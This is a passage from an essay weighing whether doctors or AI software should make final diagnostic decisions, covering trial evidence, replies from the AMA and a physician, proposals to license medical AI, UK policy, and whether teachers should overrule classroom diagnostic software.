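If software is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overrules one in 100 of its right answers makes the results worse. Few people are likely to overrule right answers that rarely. epocrates also reports, citing the *JAMA* article, that studies of algorithmic advice have often found people reluctant to follow it, especially experts.

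Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, however. If the reviewer catches cancers the AI missed and the mistakes she adds lead only to unnecessary scans, her review may be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. Her review could also raise accuracy but do more harm than good, if the mistakes she adds are more serious than the ones she corrects.

Some evidence suggests that people can improve. In Nairobi, coaching and faster software halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. In Liu and Wu's experiment, reminding doctors of their responsibility at the moment they disagreed with the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Neither study tested the AI alone, so neither shows that doctors can be taught to outperform it.

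A doctor's opinion can improve a diagnosis even when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. The clearest evidence is the study by Zöller and colleagues, in which adding one physician's list of possible diagnoses improved even the models that were more accurate than the average physician. But a formula combined the lists, so the study is as much evidence against giving doctors the final decision as it is against leaving them out.

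### The replies

The American Medical Association published a framework on the role of physicians in the same week, and its chief executive, John Whyte, answered the *JAMA* article in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He doubts that anybody with chest pain wants an emergency room where a language model treats them. Most people probably feel the same today, but that doesn't show whether a doctor or a model would treat them better. His stronger reply is that "simply performing a diagnostic test" isn't the practice of medicine. Here he accepts that AI may do better than doctors at particular tasks, and moves the dispute to what else doctors do. The association represents doctors, who also have an income to protect.

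The physician Sumant Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* by recalling past attempts to improve hospitals. He says some measures of good care are strongly linked to patients' health, while others became widespread despite weak evidence that they help. He thinks AI research risks repeating that mistake by scoring how well a system takes a history or picks a test. He cites the Kenyan trial, where AI improved the records but, he says, did not affect treatment failure.

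His general point is right, though the example supports it less well than he suggests. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also tested clinicians using AI, and they fully followed the red alerts in only a fifth of the cases reviewed, so Emanuel and his co-authors could say it illustrates their own argument. Settling this would take a trial with a third group, in which the AI's decision stands unless a safety check stops it. The breast-screening trial that put every woman's images through both procedures shows one way to do this while protecting patients.

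In an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel argues that doctors who refuse to accept AI's wider role delay decisions about how to use it and pay for it. This seems fair, since American insurers have no category for care without a clinician, according to epocrates, and someone will have to create one even if such care turns out to suit only a few tasks.

### Licensing AI

People who disagree about who should make the final decision can still agree that AI should need permission before it works alone. Robert Wachter, a physician, expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI, and the *JAMA* article criticises him for regarding AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". Yet he, Bergman and Emanuel have jointly proposed licensing medical AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on a related idea, assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are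 evaluated, Axios reports.

The comparison with doctors is helpful because they must treat real patients under supervision for years, as well as pass exams, before they get a medical licence. An exam for AI made up of written cases would have the same weakness as the existing evidence, and today's models would probably pass it easily. A regulator would learn much more from a supervised stage, which could show how the system performs with real patients and whether its supervisors improve its decisions or make them worse.

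An update can also change a model overnight for every patient it serves, whereas a doctor who passes an exam is much the same a month later. A regulator would have to decide which updates require a new test, and it would need to make somebody other than a supervising doctor liable for mistakes.

Britain is moving towards a staged approach. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government will explore letting the NHS use promising tools early, under close supervision, while evidence accumulates. The medicines regulator has promised draft guidance on software updates by the end of December. Work on liability is less advanced. The National AI Commission's minutes record that, at one of its early meetings,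 the commission agreed that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to using AI.

### Reasons for a human other than accuracy

Even if future trials prove Emanuel and his co-authors right about accuracy, people would still have reasons to want a human involved, though not all of these reasons support giving a doctor the final decision.

Accountability requires somebody to answer for a mistake, explain it and compensate the patient. A program can't do this, and English law doesn't treat it as a person that can be sued. But the accountable party doesn't have to decide each case. An NHS trust is already liable for care that its directors never see, and it could be liable for software in the same way. Holding a doctor responsible for decisions she has no time to check would give the patient somebody to blame without improving the decisions.

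Consent is a reason to let patients choose whether to accept AI-only care. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British commission found broad public support for AI in healthcare, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about its use. This is a good reason not to impose AI-only care on people, but a weaker reason to forbid it to someone who would rather have an answer from software today than see a doctor in three months.

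Sometimes the right choice depends on what a person values. An 80-year-old woman with a small, slow-growing cancer may prefer to leave it alone, while another woman with the same scan may want surgery. Even a perfect diagnosis wouldn't settle this. But the values that count are the patient's, so this argument supports leaving the final decision to her, with the doctor's help if she wants it. Doctors can misjudge what patients want, and medical training doesn't make them the authority on it.

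These arguments are easier to weigh if we separate the finding from the action. The diabetic eye software makes the final decision on whether to refer the patient, but nobody lets it decide on surgery. The *JAMA* article's list mixes the two, since diagnosis is a question of fact, while managing a patient's diabetes for 20 years involves her habits, her fears and what she is willing to give up.

### The teacher's decision

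Little evidence so far supports letting AI diagnose alone in schools, because hardly anyone has compared a program's diagnoses with teachers' diagnoses of the same pupils using an independent standard. Teachers also often know relevant facts that the software lacks, such as that a pupil has a new baby at home. For the sake of accuracy, it therefore makes sense for teachers to make the final decision for now. If software came to identify misconceptions much more reliably than teachers do, that reason would weaken, and teachers would be wise to overrule it less often.

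The decision about what to do would remain hers for a different reason. Suppose the software is certainly right that five of her pupils are adding the denominators. She can stop the lesson for them, which takes ten minutes from the other pupils, or wait until tomorrow. She may leave one of the five alone because he was in tears that morning. A more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle these choices, because they are about how to divide her time among children with competing needs.

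A patient can usually refuse a test or ask for another doctor, but a twelve-year-old pupil has to attend the lesson and can't choose who or what assesses her, so somebody else must be able to object for her. The teacher can do this for a daily exercise, since she can reverse a mistake the next morning. But a label such as dyslexia or a place in a special class can affect a child for years, so parents need a named person who can explain the decision and has the power to change it.
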